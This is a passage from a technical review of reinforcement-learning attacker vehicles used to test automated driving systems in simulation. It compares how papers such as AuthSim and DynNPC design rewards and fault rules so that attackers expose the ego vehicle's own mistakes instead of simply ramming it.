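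Programmers often call such behaviour "reward hacking". Knox and colleagues object that the term implies that the program is at fault, when it has correctly optimised a flawed reward. The same objection applies to an attacker that rams the ego vehicle's doors, because its developer rewarded any collision.

The article by Knox and colleagues concerns rewards for driving rather than for attacking, but some of its checks work equally well here. One is to take two episodes that people can easily rank and see whether the reward ranks them the same way. Knox and colleagues tried this on nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, and seven scored a drive that crashed halfway above leaving the car parked. To check an attacker's reward, a developer could compare a 10-metre cut-in that a sluggish ADS fails to handle with a collision from the side. The developer learns more from the cut-in,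 but a bonus for contact rewards both equally, so an attacker that looks for the surest crash will choose the side collision.

Another check is to look for anything the designer cares about but the reward omits, because the program won't be optimized for it. Fault and avoidability are obvious examples here.

Knox and colleagues also warn against adjusting a reward until the resulting behaviour looks right, since it may fail in situations where nobody has tried it. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. Chen and colleagues similarly settled on a β of 1 because the attackers then seemed neither too aggressive nor too conservative. That value suited two controllers in one kind of lane change, but it may be a poor choice for a junction or for attackers that can steer.

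### Is a stronger attacker always a better test?

One could object that restricting the attacker makes the safety test too easy for the ADS and might hide failures that the test ought to find. On this view, an ADS that survives the most aggressive attacker should also survive ordinary traffic, and some real drivers are just as aggressive.

The first part of this argument works only if the ADS passes. No ADS can stop in time for a 1-metre cut-in that requires braking at 12.5 m/s² when the car can brake at no more than 4 m/s². A test that every system fails doesn't help a developer choose between systems or improve any of them.

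Suppose two systems both brake at 4 metres per second squared, but one starts braking half a second after a cut-in and the other two seconds after. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the first needs a gap of about 5.6 metres to avoid a crash and the second about 13.1. Only cut-ins between these two distances distinguish the systems, because both avoid a crash at longer gaps and both crash at shorter ones. As an attacker gets better at minimising time to collision, it therefore moves towards gaps too short to show which system reacts faster.

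Gupta and colleagues' results give the objection only limited support. Training against their attacker made the ego vehicle better at driving in ordinary traffic, but only compared with a car that had never met another vehicle in training. With 50 other vehicles in the simulation, the ego vehicle that had trained alone completed at least 95% of its route in 23 of 100 trials. After training against the attacker, it did so in 49 trials, and in 61 after longer training. Practice with well-behaved traffic might have helped as much or more, but the experiment did not test this.

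The same attacker was a poor test, because its collision counts did not reflect the large improvement in ordinary driving. In 100 trials against each car, it hit the one that had trained alone 22 times and the two improved versions 34 and 28 times. A developer who judged the three by these collisions would have picked the one that drove worst in ordinary traffic. With so few trials, the differences may partly be chance, and Gupta and colleagues point out that the attacker had trained against the improved versions.

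Drivers do sometimes ram other cars deliberately, and a developer may reasonably want to know how an ADS responds. That needs a separate test with its own measure of success, such as whether the ego vehicle moved into an empty lane beside it or reduced the force of the impact. For finding ordinary driving faults, a stronger search is better once the developer has excluded attacks that no car could avoid, because each additional crash it finds is then one that the ego vehicle could have avoided.

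## Rewards and rules that stop the attacker from causing the crash itself

An attacker that is rewarded for any crash will learn to ram, so the simplest remedy is to reward something else. Chen and colleagues took a step in this direction by penalizing their attackers for breaking traffic law. Other researchers reward the attacker only, or mainly, when the ego vehicle is at fault. They need a rule for assigning fault that a computer can apply to every crash, because an attacker may train for a hundred thousand episodes, too many for people to review. Researchers can also leave fault out of the reward and restrict how the NPC vehicles may drive.

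### Paying for the ego vehicle's mistakes

*Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) places one attacker near an ego vehicle on a simulated three-lane motorway. The paper calls an attack socially acceptable if it lures the ego vehicle into a crash, with the attacker or any other car, for which the ego vehicle is responsible.

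The program assigns responsibility based on where the two cars were one time step, or one second, before the crash. If neither was on a lane marking, the rear car is responsible. If one was changing lanes and hit a car in its new lane, the lane changer is responsible. If both were moving into the same lane from opposite sides, they share the blame, but the car coming from the left gets most of it, as in Chinese traffic law.

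The reward also depends on whether the responsible car tried to prevent the crash. Zhang and colleagues borrow the term Minimal Evasive Effort (MEE) from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. In their simulator, a rear car makes this effort by braking hard, and a lane changer by abandoning the lane change. The attacker earns:

| Crash | Ego at fault, no MEE | Ego at fault, MEE | Other car at fault, MEE | Other car at fault, no MEE |
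|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crash, or lane changer hits a car in its new lane | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Two cars entering the same lane | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

It also loses 0.05 points per second, and a full point if the ego vehicle gets away.

The ego vehicle in the experiment had learned to drive by reinforcement learning and had a safety check that could overrule its choices. In a million episodes with ten cars on the road, it was responsible for 51 crashes without an attacker and 1,172 with one. In 821 of the 1,172, it did not try to avoid the crash, which had never happened without the attacker. This was partly because its own training had treated all crashes alike. In one episode, it hit the car in front when it could have let the car behind hit it instead.

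But the reward did not stop the attacker from causing crashes itself. In the same million episodes, Zhang and colleagues classify another 657 crashes under a code meaning that the other car was responsible but tried to avoid the collision. The other car was the attacker in 656 of them. But in the paper's text, they count this code among the crashes for which the ego vehicle was responsible. By the paper's own definitions, the other car was to blame for more than a third of the published crashes. The true share may be higher, because they give no figure for crashes in which the other car was responsible and made no effort to avoid the collision.

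### Counting the time spent driving badly

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, consider the whole run when assigning fault, since a single instant before the crash gives little evidence. Adaptive stress testing searches for a system's most likely failure by penalizing the attacker for unusual actions. On its own, it often finds failures such as a pedestrian walking into a car that has already stopped. An earlier paper on the method, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), left a tighter definition of the events of interest to future work.

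Corso and colleagues took that definition from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal set of driving rules from Mobileye. At each time step, RSS classifies the ego vehicle's response as proper or improper. It is improper only if a collision threatens and the car isn't doing what the rules require, such as braking hard enough. Let f be the fraction of time steps with an improper response. The reward is:

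- 0 for a crash in which f exceeds a chosen threshold;
- −M for each step before the end of the run, where M measures how unusual the attacker's action was;
- −A − B × f if time runs out without such a crash, where A and B are large constants.

The sign in front of B looks like a misprint. Corso and colleagues include f because they assume a run with more improper driving is closer to a crash and should therefore lose fewer points. The printed formula instead deducts more points from such a run, so a developer who copied it would steer the search away from the ego vehicle's mistakes.

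In their experiment, the attacker was a pedestrian at a crossing, and the program also controlled the errors in the car's sensor readings. They sampled 1,000 runs under the ordinary reward and 1,000 under the RSS reward. Most crashes under the ordinary reward were not the car's fault. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove by. Under the RSS reward, the car drove improperly at some point in every crash run, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In a typical case, the pedestrian stepped out in front and the car failed to stop because of the sensor errors.

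This may not apply to attacking vehicles, which can cut in or brake in front of the ego vehicle. The experiment also used a response time of zero, because the simulated car had no delay. With that setting, an ADS that needs half a second to react would appear to drive improperly at the start of every emergency.

### Penalising aggression instead of judging fault

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*, don't try to work out who caused a crash. They make aggressive driving so expensive that the attackers should avoid it. The Hazard Arbitration Reward is:

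R = R_C + P

The collision reward, R_C, is 10 if the ego vehicle collides with anything and zero otherwise. The penalty, P, is −10.5 if the attacker changes lanes or exceeds a limit on acceleration, and zero otherwise. The formula shows this limited quantity as a speed, v, but the text defines it as acceleration. A small extra reward for distance speeds up training.

An attacker that changes lanes once and then causes a crash ends up with −0.5 points, so it does better to cause the crash without changing lanes. With two or three attackers, the program learned to box the ego vehicle in. In one motorway scenario, one attacker drove ahead of the ego vehicle and another beside it, and the ego vehicle crashed while trying to overtake between them. In another, the attackers occupied the next lane, and the ego vehicle failed to slow down and hit the car ahead.

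These attacks separated good controllers from bad ones. Three attackers made one learned controller crash in 58.2% of motorway runs and another in only 3.7%. Liu and colleagues treat such figures as the rate of crashes the ego vehicle caused. They support this with examples they consider obvious, but do not count how many crashes were the ego vehicle's fault. Their reward doesn't check who was at fault either, so an attacker that stays in its lane, gently catches up with the ego vehicle and hits it from behind earns the full 10 points.

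Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler scheme, which depends only on who collides:

| Who collides | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|
| Only the ego vehicle | 1 |
| The ego vehicle and the attacker | 0.5 |
| Only the attacker | −1 |
| Neither | 0 |

The attacker is meant to make the ego vehicle fail while driving properly itself, but it still earns half a point for ramming. If ramming works nine times in ten, it earns an average of 0.45 points per attempt. Luring the ego vehicle into a third car earns a full point, so it is the better strategy only if it works more than 45% of the time, which is unlikely against a competent automated driving system. Srinivasan and colleagues judge the attacker by how much it lowers the ego vehicle's reward, but ramming would lower that too.

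### Ranking crashes by fault

*AdvScene*, a program from September 2026, does without an aggressive driver. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, let it choose only where one added vehicle starts, how it is moving at that moment and where it is heading. Ordinary driving models then control all the vehicles. After the run, AdvScene goes down this list and receives the first reward that applies:

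| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid scene, for example a collision with the ego vehicle within the first second | −1 |
| Collision that is the ego vehicle's fault | 1 |
| Time to collision under 3 seconds because the ego vehicle is closing in on another | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Any other collision | 0 |
| The added vehicle approaches the ego vehicle | up to 0.3 |

A near miss that the ego vehicle causes by its own movement therefore ranks above a crash in which another vehicle drives into it. This ranking makes sense for a developer who wants to find faults in the ADS.

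The test of fault is much cruder. A collision counts as the ego vehicle's fault if its front edge makes contact while it is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second. Under this rule, the ego vehicle is not at fault if it is stationary or hit from behind. But it is also not at fault if it changes lanes carelessly and scrapes another car with its side, and it is at fault if it runs into a car that cuts in a metre ahead. Wu and colleagues admit that a slight change to the starting scene can move a collision from one category to the other. To make training less sensitive to these changes, they give collisions that are not the ego vehicle's fault a fixed reward of zero.

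In tests with twelve combinations of driving models, the ego vehicle collided in 1.34% of runs that started from recorded scenes and was at fault in 0.15%. With AdvScene's scenes, it collided in 4.20% of runs and was at fault in 0.97%, more than six times as often. Training with the reward had raised the share of collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault from 15% to 23%, but ScenarioDreamer, a scene generator with no training in causing danger, also reached about 23%. AdvScene's main achievement is that it produces more of the useful crashes, where the ego vehicle is at fault, but it also produces many more where the ego vehicle is not.

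### NPC vehicles that obey the rules

A developer can also bar the NPC vehicles from manoeuvres that would make a crash their fault. *DynNPC*, which first appeared in 2024 as AdvFuzz, uses this approach to test Apollo.

In the 2026 version, each NPC vehicle chooses its manoeuvres during the run, based on the traffic lights and the ego vehicle's behaviour. It must obey signals and speed limits, and it may not change lanes across a solid line or too close to the ego vehicle. It may brake in front of the ego vehicle only if the gap is at least 30 metres, and no harder than Apollo can (8 metres per second squared). If it is behind the ego vehicle in the same lane, it may not speed up beyond the ego vehicle's speed. Within these limits, it follows a yielding, adversarial or overtaking strategy. A genetic algorithm searches over the rest of the scenario.

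The results differ between versions of the paper. Each figure below comes from 12-hour runs with Apollo 8.0 or, for the intermediate version, from the same kind of test on Apollo:

| Version | Road | Violations caused by the ADS |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (AdvFuzz) | Two-lane urban road | 87.0% (470 of 540) |
| 2024 (AdvFuzz) | Four-lane motorway | 68.5% (233 of 340) |
| Intermediate, apparently 2025 | Straight road | 80.5% (154 of 191) |
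| Intermediate, apparently 2025 | Crossroads | 82.3% (71 of 86) |

The 2026 version reports that the share was on average 125% higher than with four other generators, so it more than doubled.

These are shares of all violations, not only collisions. A violation can also be a failure to reach the destination or contact with a forbidden line. The 2024 version discards collisions that were an NPC vehicle's fault and attributes every other violation to Apollo. For example, if an NPC vehicle drives slowly, Apollo may stay behind it and never arrive, which is a kind of fault but very different from a crash.

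Another weakness of the comparison with other generators is that, in the 2024 version, a program decided who had caused AdvFuzz's violations, while two of the paper's authors judged its rivals' violations by hand. They blamed Apollo for only 14% of the violations that AV-Fuzzer found. Li and colleagues, who built AV-Fuzzer, had blamed Apollo for every crash in their own experiments. Li's team used a much older version of Apollo, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, and the verdict seems to depend a good deal on who is judging.

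A higher share of ADS-caused violations isn't necessarily better for a developer. In the intermediate version, NPC vehicles that used only the adversarial strategy on the straight road produced a lower share than the mixture of strategies (69% against 80%), but almost twice as many ADS-caused violations in the same time (291 against 154). The mixture did find slightly more distinct types on average (11.7 against 10), and a developer looking for bugs would probably care most about that.

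Apollo was clearly at fault in some of the bugs. In one run, it stopped at a red light with its front end over the line, lost sight of the signal, and drove through the junction. In another, two NPC vehicles had collided and stopped. Apollo mistook them for a single vehicle in the next lane and drove into one of them.

DoppelTest, which Huai and colleagues published in 2023, goes further and has every vehicle run the ADS. No vehicle can then be more reckless than the software under test, and any collision a vehicle causes reveals a mistake in that software. The drawback is that the traffic contains no human errors. DoppelTest also feeds the vehicles' true positions directly to Apollo, as *DynNPC* points out, so it could not have found a bug in which Apollo mistakes two cars for one. It was also slow, needing 94 minutes for each ADS-caused violation in the intermediate version's tests on a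 straight road, while *DynNPC* needed less than five.

### How an attacker can get the ego vehicle blamed

If a rule blames the rear car for every rear-end crash, an attacker can earn reward by getting in front of the ego vehicle and braking as hard as possible. People who stage crashes for insurance money use the same tactic. None of these papers reports that its attacker deliberately exploited the fault rule, but several of the rules reward this tactic.

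Suppose both cars are driving at 30 metres per second and can brake equally hard. To avoid a crash, the ego vehicle needs a gap equal to its speed times its reaction time, which is 30 metres if it reacts in one second. An attacker that cuts in 10 metres ahead and brakes at once leaves it a third of a second to react. Under the reward of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker gets half a point for the resulting crash even if the ego vehicle braked as hard as possible, provided that the attacker had finished its lane change by the last time step before the collision. Their program also discounts future rewards by 10% per second, so a full point seven seconds away is worth less than half a point now. The attacker may therefore learn to cause a quick crash rather than attempt a slower attack that exposes a real mistake by the ego vehicle.

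In Zhang and colleagues' results, the attacker probably gamed the reward. The largest group of crashes that they blame on the ego vehicle, 504 of the 1,172, happened when it moved into the middle lane from the left while the attacker moved in from the right. If the two cars had swapped sides, the attacker would have lost 0.8 points instead of gaining them. An ADS should look out for a car entering the same lane, so these crashes may well show a weakness. But the attacker made the same mistake at the same time, and it escaped blame only because it came from the right.

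The program that assigned liability in the 2024 version of *DynNPC* has a similar weakness. A vehicle changing lanes is at fault until it completes the change, after which a car that hits it from behind is at fault. In one type of crash that the paper lists as an Apollo failure, an NPC vehicle completes a lane change a short distance ahead of Apollo, which does not slow down in time and hits it. This closely resembles the late cut-in that *AuthSim* classes as unreasonable. Whether Apollo could have avoided the crash depends on the gap and the closing speed, but the liability program uses neither. The 30-metre rule for braking in the 2026 version is a better safeguard because it gives the ego vehicle one second to react at 30 metres per second and two seconds at 15.

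A fault rule is harder for the attacker to exploit if it covers more than the last second. Mobileye's model does this because it includes when the situation became dangerous, but Zhang and colleagues left this part out. They recommend that anyone who includes it give the attacker a neural network with memory, since the attacker's reward would then depend on earlier events in the run.

### What a ban on lane changes removes

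Forbidding the dangerous manoeuvre prevents this kind of gaming, but it also removes hazards that an ADS has to handle. Under the Hazard Arbitration Reward, an attacker that cuts in 20 metres ahead loses 10.5 points, the same as one that cuts in at 1 metre. Even if the ego vehicle reacts so slowly that it crashes after the 20-metre cut-in, the attacker's total reward is still negative, so it learns to avoid that manoeuvre.

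The 2024 version of *DynNPC* found ten types of ADS-caused violation on the two-lane road, six of which involved an NPC vehicle changing lanes or trying to. The Hazard Arbitration Reward penalises lane changes, so it would have discouraged attackers from the manoeuvres in all six. Liu and colleagues, who proposed this reward, criticise a 2019 method by Wachi because its reward for normal driving restricts the attackers too much and rules out many crashes for which the ego vehicle is responsible. The same criticism applies to their own lane-change penalty.

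A developer could instead penalise only lane changes that leave too little room, but it is difficult to choose the minimum gap. In the earlier comparison of a quick and a slow ADS, the two systems' results differed only for cut-ins between about 5.6 and 13.1 metres. *DynNPC* requires a minimum gap of 30 metres for braking. Applying the same minimum to cut-ins would exclude that entire range, and both systems would pass.

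## Rewarding the attacker for where it drives: AuthSim's three regions

A ten-metre gap is ample for a cut-in when two cars are driving at almost the same speed, but too short when one is closing in on the other at 15 metres per second. Instead of a fixed minimum gap, AuthSim, the program by Yang and colleagues, therefore uses distances that grow with the closing speed. It divides the road ahead of the ego vehicle into three regions and rewards the attacker for driving in them. The middle region is meant to earn the highest reward, because a cut-in there is dangerous but leaves the ego vehicle some chance of avoiding a crash. Since the reward depends on where the attacker drives, the program doesn't have to work out who was at fault after a crash.

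### Three distances that grow with the closing speed

The nearest region is the danger region, where even instant full braking comes too late. Let v_e be the ego vehicle's speed, v_n the NPC vehicle's speed and a the ego vehicle's hardest braking. The ego vehicle needs (v_e − v_n)/a seconds to slow down to the NPC vehicle's speed. The danger distance is what the ego vehicle travels in that time, minus what the NPC vehicle travels at a steady speed:

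d_danger = (v_e² − v_n²)/(2a) − v_n(v_e − v_n)/a = (v_e − v_n)²/(2a)

The danger distance is the closing speed squared divided by twice the maximum deceleration. In the motorway example, an ego vehicle that brakes at 4 metres per second squared slows from 30 to 25 metres per second in 1.25 seconds. It travels 34.4 metres in that time and the NPC vehicle travels 31.3, so the danger distance is 3.1 metres.

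At this gap, DRAC equals the braking limit and TTB is zero, so the danger distance adds no information to the older measures. But unlike a reward based on DRAC, AuthSim's reward can be lower in the danger region than in the region beyond it.

The boundary region extends from the danger distance to the boundary distance, which allows for a response time ρ. The formula assumes that the ego vehicle accelerates as hard as it can, at a rate c, until it responds, and then brakes fully. With v as the closing speed:

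d_boundary = vρ + cρ²/2 + (v + cρ)²/(2a)

The safety distance, the outer edge of the third region, comes from the same formula with a very gentle braking rate in place of *a*. Yang and colleagues set *ρ* to 0.3 seconds, *c* to 2 metres per second squared and the gentle braking rate to 0.2.

In the motorway example, the gap shrinks by 1.6 metres during the response time and the closing speed rises to 5.6 metres per second. Full braking uses up another 3.9 metres, which makes the boundary distance 5.5 metres. Gentle braking uses up 78.4 metres, for a safety distance of 80. Other closing speeds give very different regions:

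| Closing speed | Danger distance | Boundary distance | Safety distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 0.1 m | 1.0 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 17.6 m |
| 5 m/s | 3.1 m | 5.5 m | 80 m |
| 10 m/s | 12.5 m | 17.1 m | 284 m |

Yang and colleagues adapted these distances from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the Mobileye rules that Corso and colleagues used to judge the ego vehicle's driving. In the original version, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the car behind must keep a gap large enough that it will not hit the car in front whatever that car does, including braking abruptly. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula:

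d_min = v_r ρ + cρ²/2 + (v_r + cρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, b_r is the braking the rear car can reliably achieve, and b_f is the front car's hardest braking. If both cars brake at 4 metres per second squared, the motorway example requires a gap of 48 metres, almost nine times AuthSim's boundary distance.

The difference arises because AuthSim's formulas use a constant speed for the attacker, although the attacker can brake fully. Suppose the attacker cuts in 5.5 metres ahead and immediately brakes as hard as the ego vehicle can. If the ego vehicle holds its speed for 0.3 seconds and then brakes fully, it still hits the attacker after about 0.9 seconds, because the closing speed does not fall while both cars brake equally hard.

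### Why ramming no longer pays

AuthSim treats each NPC vehicle as a rectangle. At every time step, it measures how much of the rectangle lies in each region, multiplies each area by that region's weight, and adds up the results. The criticality objective is the sum over all T time steps and all N NPC vehicles:

J = Σ_t Σ_i (P_danger × S_danger + P_boundary × S_boundary + P_safety × S_safety)

S is the area of the NPC vehicle inside a region, and P is that region's weight. The reward for a single time step is its contribution to the sum.

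An attacker behind the ego vehicle covers none of these regions, and one beside it covers at most a thin strip, because Yang and colleagues set the sideways distances to small fixed values. Ramming the ego vehicle's doors or rear therefore earns almost no reward. It also ends the training episode, so the attacker loses any reward it could have earned by getting in front.

Yang and colleagues write that the score also depends on whether the scenario ends in a collision, but neither their objective nor their reward includes a term for this. With the reward as printed, the attacker receives no more reward after any crash, so its best strategy might be to stay just ahead of the ego vehicle without being hit.

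Two features of AuthSim limit this. If the attacker matches the ego vehicle's speed, the boundary region shrinks to about 14 centimetres, so the attacker can collect reward steadily only while the ego vehicle is catching up with it. An episode also ends when the program switches to another attacker, so the attacker loses little reward by crashing late in an episode.

Because the reward adds up over time, the attacker also has a reason to cut in early. If it moves in front at a gap of 50 metres and holds its speed, it collects the safety region's reward for almost nine seconds before the gap shrinks to 5.5 metres. But a competent ADS will slow down in that time, and the boundary region will then shrink before the attacker can enter it. A late cut-in avoids this problem, so the best time to cut in depends on how much larger the reward is in the boundary region than in the safety region.

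### What the attacker observes and does

The program chooses the attacker from the NPC vehicles within 75 metres of the ego vehicle. It picks a slower vehicle ahead that is at risk of a collision, or the nearest vehicle if there isn't one. It repeats the choice at fixed intervals.

The attacker's policy receives nine inputs. Three are the current danger, boundary and safety distances. The others are the attacker's position, whether it is in the ego vehicle's lane, the distances between the two vehicles along and across the road, their overall distance apart, and their relative speed.

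This list includes nothing about the rest of the traffic, but Yang and colleagues' description of the workflow says the policy also receives the positions, lanes and speeds of the background vehicles. They don't explain the discrepancy. It matters because an attacker that can't observe the other vehicles can't tell whether the ego vehicle has a free lane to escape into. In either case, the reward doesn't depend on whether there is an escape route.

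At each step, the policy chooses one of five actions, the same ones that produced swerves in the earlier example. Yang and colleagues kept the list short to speed up training. AuthSim changes which positions the attacker is rewarded for but leaves it the same coarse controls for reaching them.

### Results from 1,000 scenarios per method

Yang and colleagues trained the attacker for 20,000 episodes on a three-lane motorway in highway-env, a simple simulator of vehicle movements. Each episode began with random positions and speeds. They trained three other attackers in the same way with rewards based on TTC, TTB and DRAC, and also ran NADE. They then generated 1,000 scenarios with each method.

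A collision was "valid" if the ego vehicle ran into an NPC vehicle and "invalid" if an NPC vehicle ran into the ego vehicle. For crashes after an NPC vehicle's lane change, Yang and colleagues also measured the distance between the two vehicles when the NPC vehicle touched the lane marking, and the time from then until impact.

| Method | Valid collisions | All collisions | Valid share | Mean cut-in distance | Mean time to impact |
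|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthSim | 270 | 287 | 94.1% | 7.22 m | 0.75 s |
| TTC | 222 | 290 | 76.6% | 4.63 m | 0.49 s |
| DRAC | 205 | 290 | 70.7% | 6.86 m | 0.59 s |
| TTB | 162 | 256 | 63.3% | 5.57 m | 0.63 s |
| NADE | 116 | 192 | 60.4% | 5.73 m | 0.53 s |

AuthSim's clearest improvement is that its attacker ran into the ego vehicle in only 8 scenarios, compared with 49 for TTC, 69 for DRAC and 72 for TTB. The four attackers differed only in their rewards, so this is good evidence that rewarding an attacker for its position discourages ramming. The total number of collisions hardly fell, so AuthSim mostly replaced one kind of crash with another.

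The evidence that AuthSim's cut-ins are more realistic is weaker. Yang and colleagues' headline result is that its cut-in distance is 5.25% longer and its time to impact 27.12% longer than with DRAC, which they call the best of the rival methods. DRAC had the longest cut-in distance of the rivals, but TTB had the longest time to impact, and AuthSim's was only 19% longer than TTB's. They report one set of 1,000 scenarios for each method. Training an attacker twice with the same reward can produce different behaviour, so the 36-centimetre lead over DRAC in cut-in distance could easily be chance. The TTB result is also doubtful because of the possible sign error in its formula.

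A smaller problem is that the paper's collision counts are inconsistent. A second table, which shows how many valid collisions involved an NPC vehicle changing lanes, gives totals of 212 for TTC, 155 for TTB and 200 for DRAC. These are 10, 7 and 5 lower than in the main results, and Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The totals for AuthSim and NADE are the same in both tables, and AuthSim comes first with either set of numbers.

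The comparison with NADE is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues describe NADE as picking a vehicle near the ego vehicle at random, but Feng and colleagues, who developed it, select the vehicle with the highest criticality. To calculate a vehicle's criticality, they multiply the natural probability of each possible manoeuvre by the chance that it leads to a crash, then add up the results. NADE caused 46 crashes per 1,000 runs in Feng and colleagues' tests, compared with 192 in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

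The length of the runs may explain the gap. Feng and colleagues used runs of 400 metres, and at their crash rate, runs would have to be about 1.8 kilometres long to produce 192 crashes per 1,000. Yang and colleagues used a fixed distance but don't report it. In any case, a low raw collision count doesn't mean that a method built to estimate crash rates has failed.

### A valid collision may still be the attacker's fault

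The label "valid" indicates which vehicle ran into the other, but not whether the ego vehicle made a mistake. In 232 of AuthSim's 270 valid collisions, an NPC vehicle had been changing lanes. Feng and colleagues note that a rear-end crash by the ego vehicle can also result from another vehicle's reckless cut-in. Yang and colleagues themselves give a late cut-in as an example of an unreasonable attack, yet it would count as valid because the ego vehicle rear-ends the attacker.

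Xiao and colleagues also ask that the attacker start from a plausible position in traffic and create a conflict that the ego vehicle can avoid. AuthSim does not check whether the conflict is avoidable, whereas *SaFeR* (2026) has a driving program that can react take over the ego vehicle to test whether the scenarios can be survived, and reports the result as a "solution rate".

A rough calculation from the averages in the AuthSim paper suggests that braking could not have prevented the average crash. If a gap of 7.22 metres disappears in 0.75 seconds, the closing speed is about 9.6 metres per second. At that speed, AuthSim's formulas give a danger distance of 11.6 metres and a boundary distance of 16.1 metres. The average cut-in before a crash was therefore well inside the danger region, where even instant full braking comes too late. Full braking for the entire 0.75 seconds would have shortened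 the car's travel by only 1.1 metres.

This calculation combines two averages, and individual crashes will differ from them. The attacker may also have braked after it crossed the line, in which case the initial closing speed was lower. If it braked at 4 metres per second squared throughout, the initial closing speed was about 8.1 metres per second and the danger distance 8.3 metres, which is still more than 7.22 metres.

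The calculation also assumes that Yang and colleagues measured the distance from bumper to bumper. If they measured between the centres of the cars, the true gaps were shorter by about a car's length. But then TTC's average of 4.63 metres would put the attacker's rear bumper roughly level with the ego vehicle's front bumper when the attacker reached the line, which doesn't fit well with so many rear-end crashes.

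Even so, the result doesn't prove that most of these crashes were unavoidable. The ego vehicle may sometimes have had a free lane to steer into. The averages also leave out the 713 runs without a collision, in which the attacker may have cut in earlier and the ego vehicle may have responded in time. Yang and colleagues could settle much of this by reporting how many crashes began in each of their three regions.

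### A boundary region half a second deep

Suppose the attacker always cut in with its rear bumper in the boundary region, as Yang and colleagues intended. With their settings, this region is 0.45 times the closing speed, plus 0.135 metres, deep. The ego vehicle covers that distance in 0.48 seconds at a closing speed of 5 metres per second, and in 0.46 seconds at 10 metres per second. If the attacker holds its speed, braking can therefore prevent the crash only if the ADS brakes fully within about half a second.

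In the same example, AuthSim's boundary region lies between 3.1 and 5.5 metres. Both the quick and the slow system compared earlier would crash at those distances, so cut-ins there are too demanding to distinguish them. Their results differed only for cut-ins between 5.6 and 13.1 metres.

A developer can correct this with a longer response time. Setting ρ to two seconds increases the boundary distance to 24.1 metres, which covers the entire useful range. The experiment's 0.3 seconds is also much shorter than the response time of the careful human driver whom regulators use as a reference.

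The regions also depend on the braking limit. In this example, a car that can brake at 10 metres per second squared has a danger distance of only 1.25 metres, so the regions need to be set for the brakes of the car under test.

### The missing weights

Yang and colleagues don't report the values of P_danger, P_boundary and P_safety, so readers can't reproduce the attacker from the paper alone. These weights also determine whether the attacker prefers the boundary region. No independent replication seems to have appeared since the paper's release in February 2025.

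In the motorway example, the boundary region is 2.4 metres deep, so a 4.5-metre-long attacker in front of the ego vehicle is longer than the region meant to attract it. When its rear bumper is 3.1 metres from the ego vehicle, the attacker covers the whole boundary region, and its remaining 2.1 metres lie in the safety region. If the gap shrinks to 1 metre, the attacker still covers the whole boundary region, but the other 2.1 metres lie in the danger region. The attacker will prefer the larger gap only if the safety region has a higher weight than the danger region.

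Yang and colleagues' description suggests the opposite. They start with a uniform distribution, then lower the probability of the safety region and raise the probability of the boundary region. If "uniform" means a third for each region, the danger region ends up with a higher weight than the safety region. The attacker would then get the most reward per time step at a gap of about 1 metre, where the ego vehicle cannot brake in time. This might help explain the very short gaps in the results, but nobody can check it without the weights.

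The boundary weight must also be large, because the ego vehicle passes through that region quickly. In the earlier example, the attacker moves in front at 50 metres and holds its speed. If the ego vehicle fails to react and runs into it, the attacker earns more from the safety region than from the boundary region unless the boundary weight is over 20 times the safety weight.

### Realism without a comparison to real driving

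The weights are meant to make the attacks realistic as well as dangerous. Yang and colleagues believe that real vehicles are mostly found in the boundary and safety regions and very rarely in the danger region. They draw this distribution as a bell-shaped curve but don't fit it to data, arguing that existing datasets seldom contain the necessary detail and that collecting more would be expensive.

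But the driving data behind NADE, which also supply AuthSim's background traffic, contain this kind of detail. Feng and colleagues recorded positions and speeds ten times a second, calculated how often each combination of gap and relative speed occurred, and offer the processed distributions on request. Yang and colleagues could at least have checked their assumption against these distributions.

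Better data would not be enough, because AuthSim uses the probabilities as rewards. If real vehicles spent 60% of their time in one region and 40% in another, an attacker trained on those weights would stay in the first region, which has the higher reward, for as long as it could. To make the attacker's positions match those of human drivers, the reward would have to penalise the difference between the two distributions.

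Yang and colleagues treat longer cut-in distances and times as evidence of realism, but compare them only with those of other attackers. AuthSim does less well against ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues counted a cut-in when an NPC vehicle moved in front of the ego vehicle with a time headway of 1.5 seconds or less. Headway is the gap divided by the speed of the car behind, so at 30 metres per second this means a gap of up to 45 metres. Their simulation of natural motorway traffic produced no such cut-ins in 2,000 kilometres. Real motorways surely have some, but AuthSim's average cut-in distance of 7.22 metres is a headway of only 0.24 seconds at the same speed.

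AuthSim's results also all come from one driving policy on one type of road. Feng and colleagues had trained the ego vehicle's policy by reinforcement learning, and in their simulation of natural traffic it crashed once every 1.54 million miles, whereas American drivers have a highway accident about every 479,000 miles. That made it a reasonable choice, but a policy that brakes later or changes lanes more readily might crash in quite different situations. The simulator also had no junctions, oncoming traffic or pedestrians, and AuthSim's regions would miss many of the dangers these create because they extend only forwards. For example, a car that runs a red light and hits the ego vehicle from the side may never enter the road ahead of it, so AuthSim would give the attacker almost no reward for a mistake that human drivers do make.

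## Keeping the attacker's driving close to human driving

AuthSim relies on an assumption about human driving, while other methods use a model trained on recordings of it. They search for attacker movements that cause a crash and penalise those that are unlikely under the model. STRIVE established this approach in 2022.

### How STRIVE searches for a plausible crash

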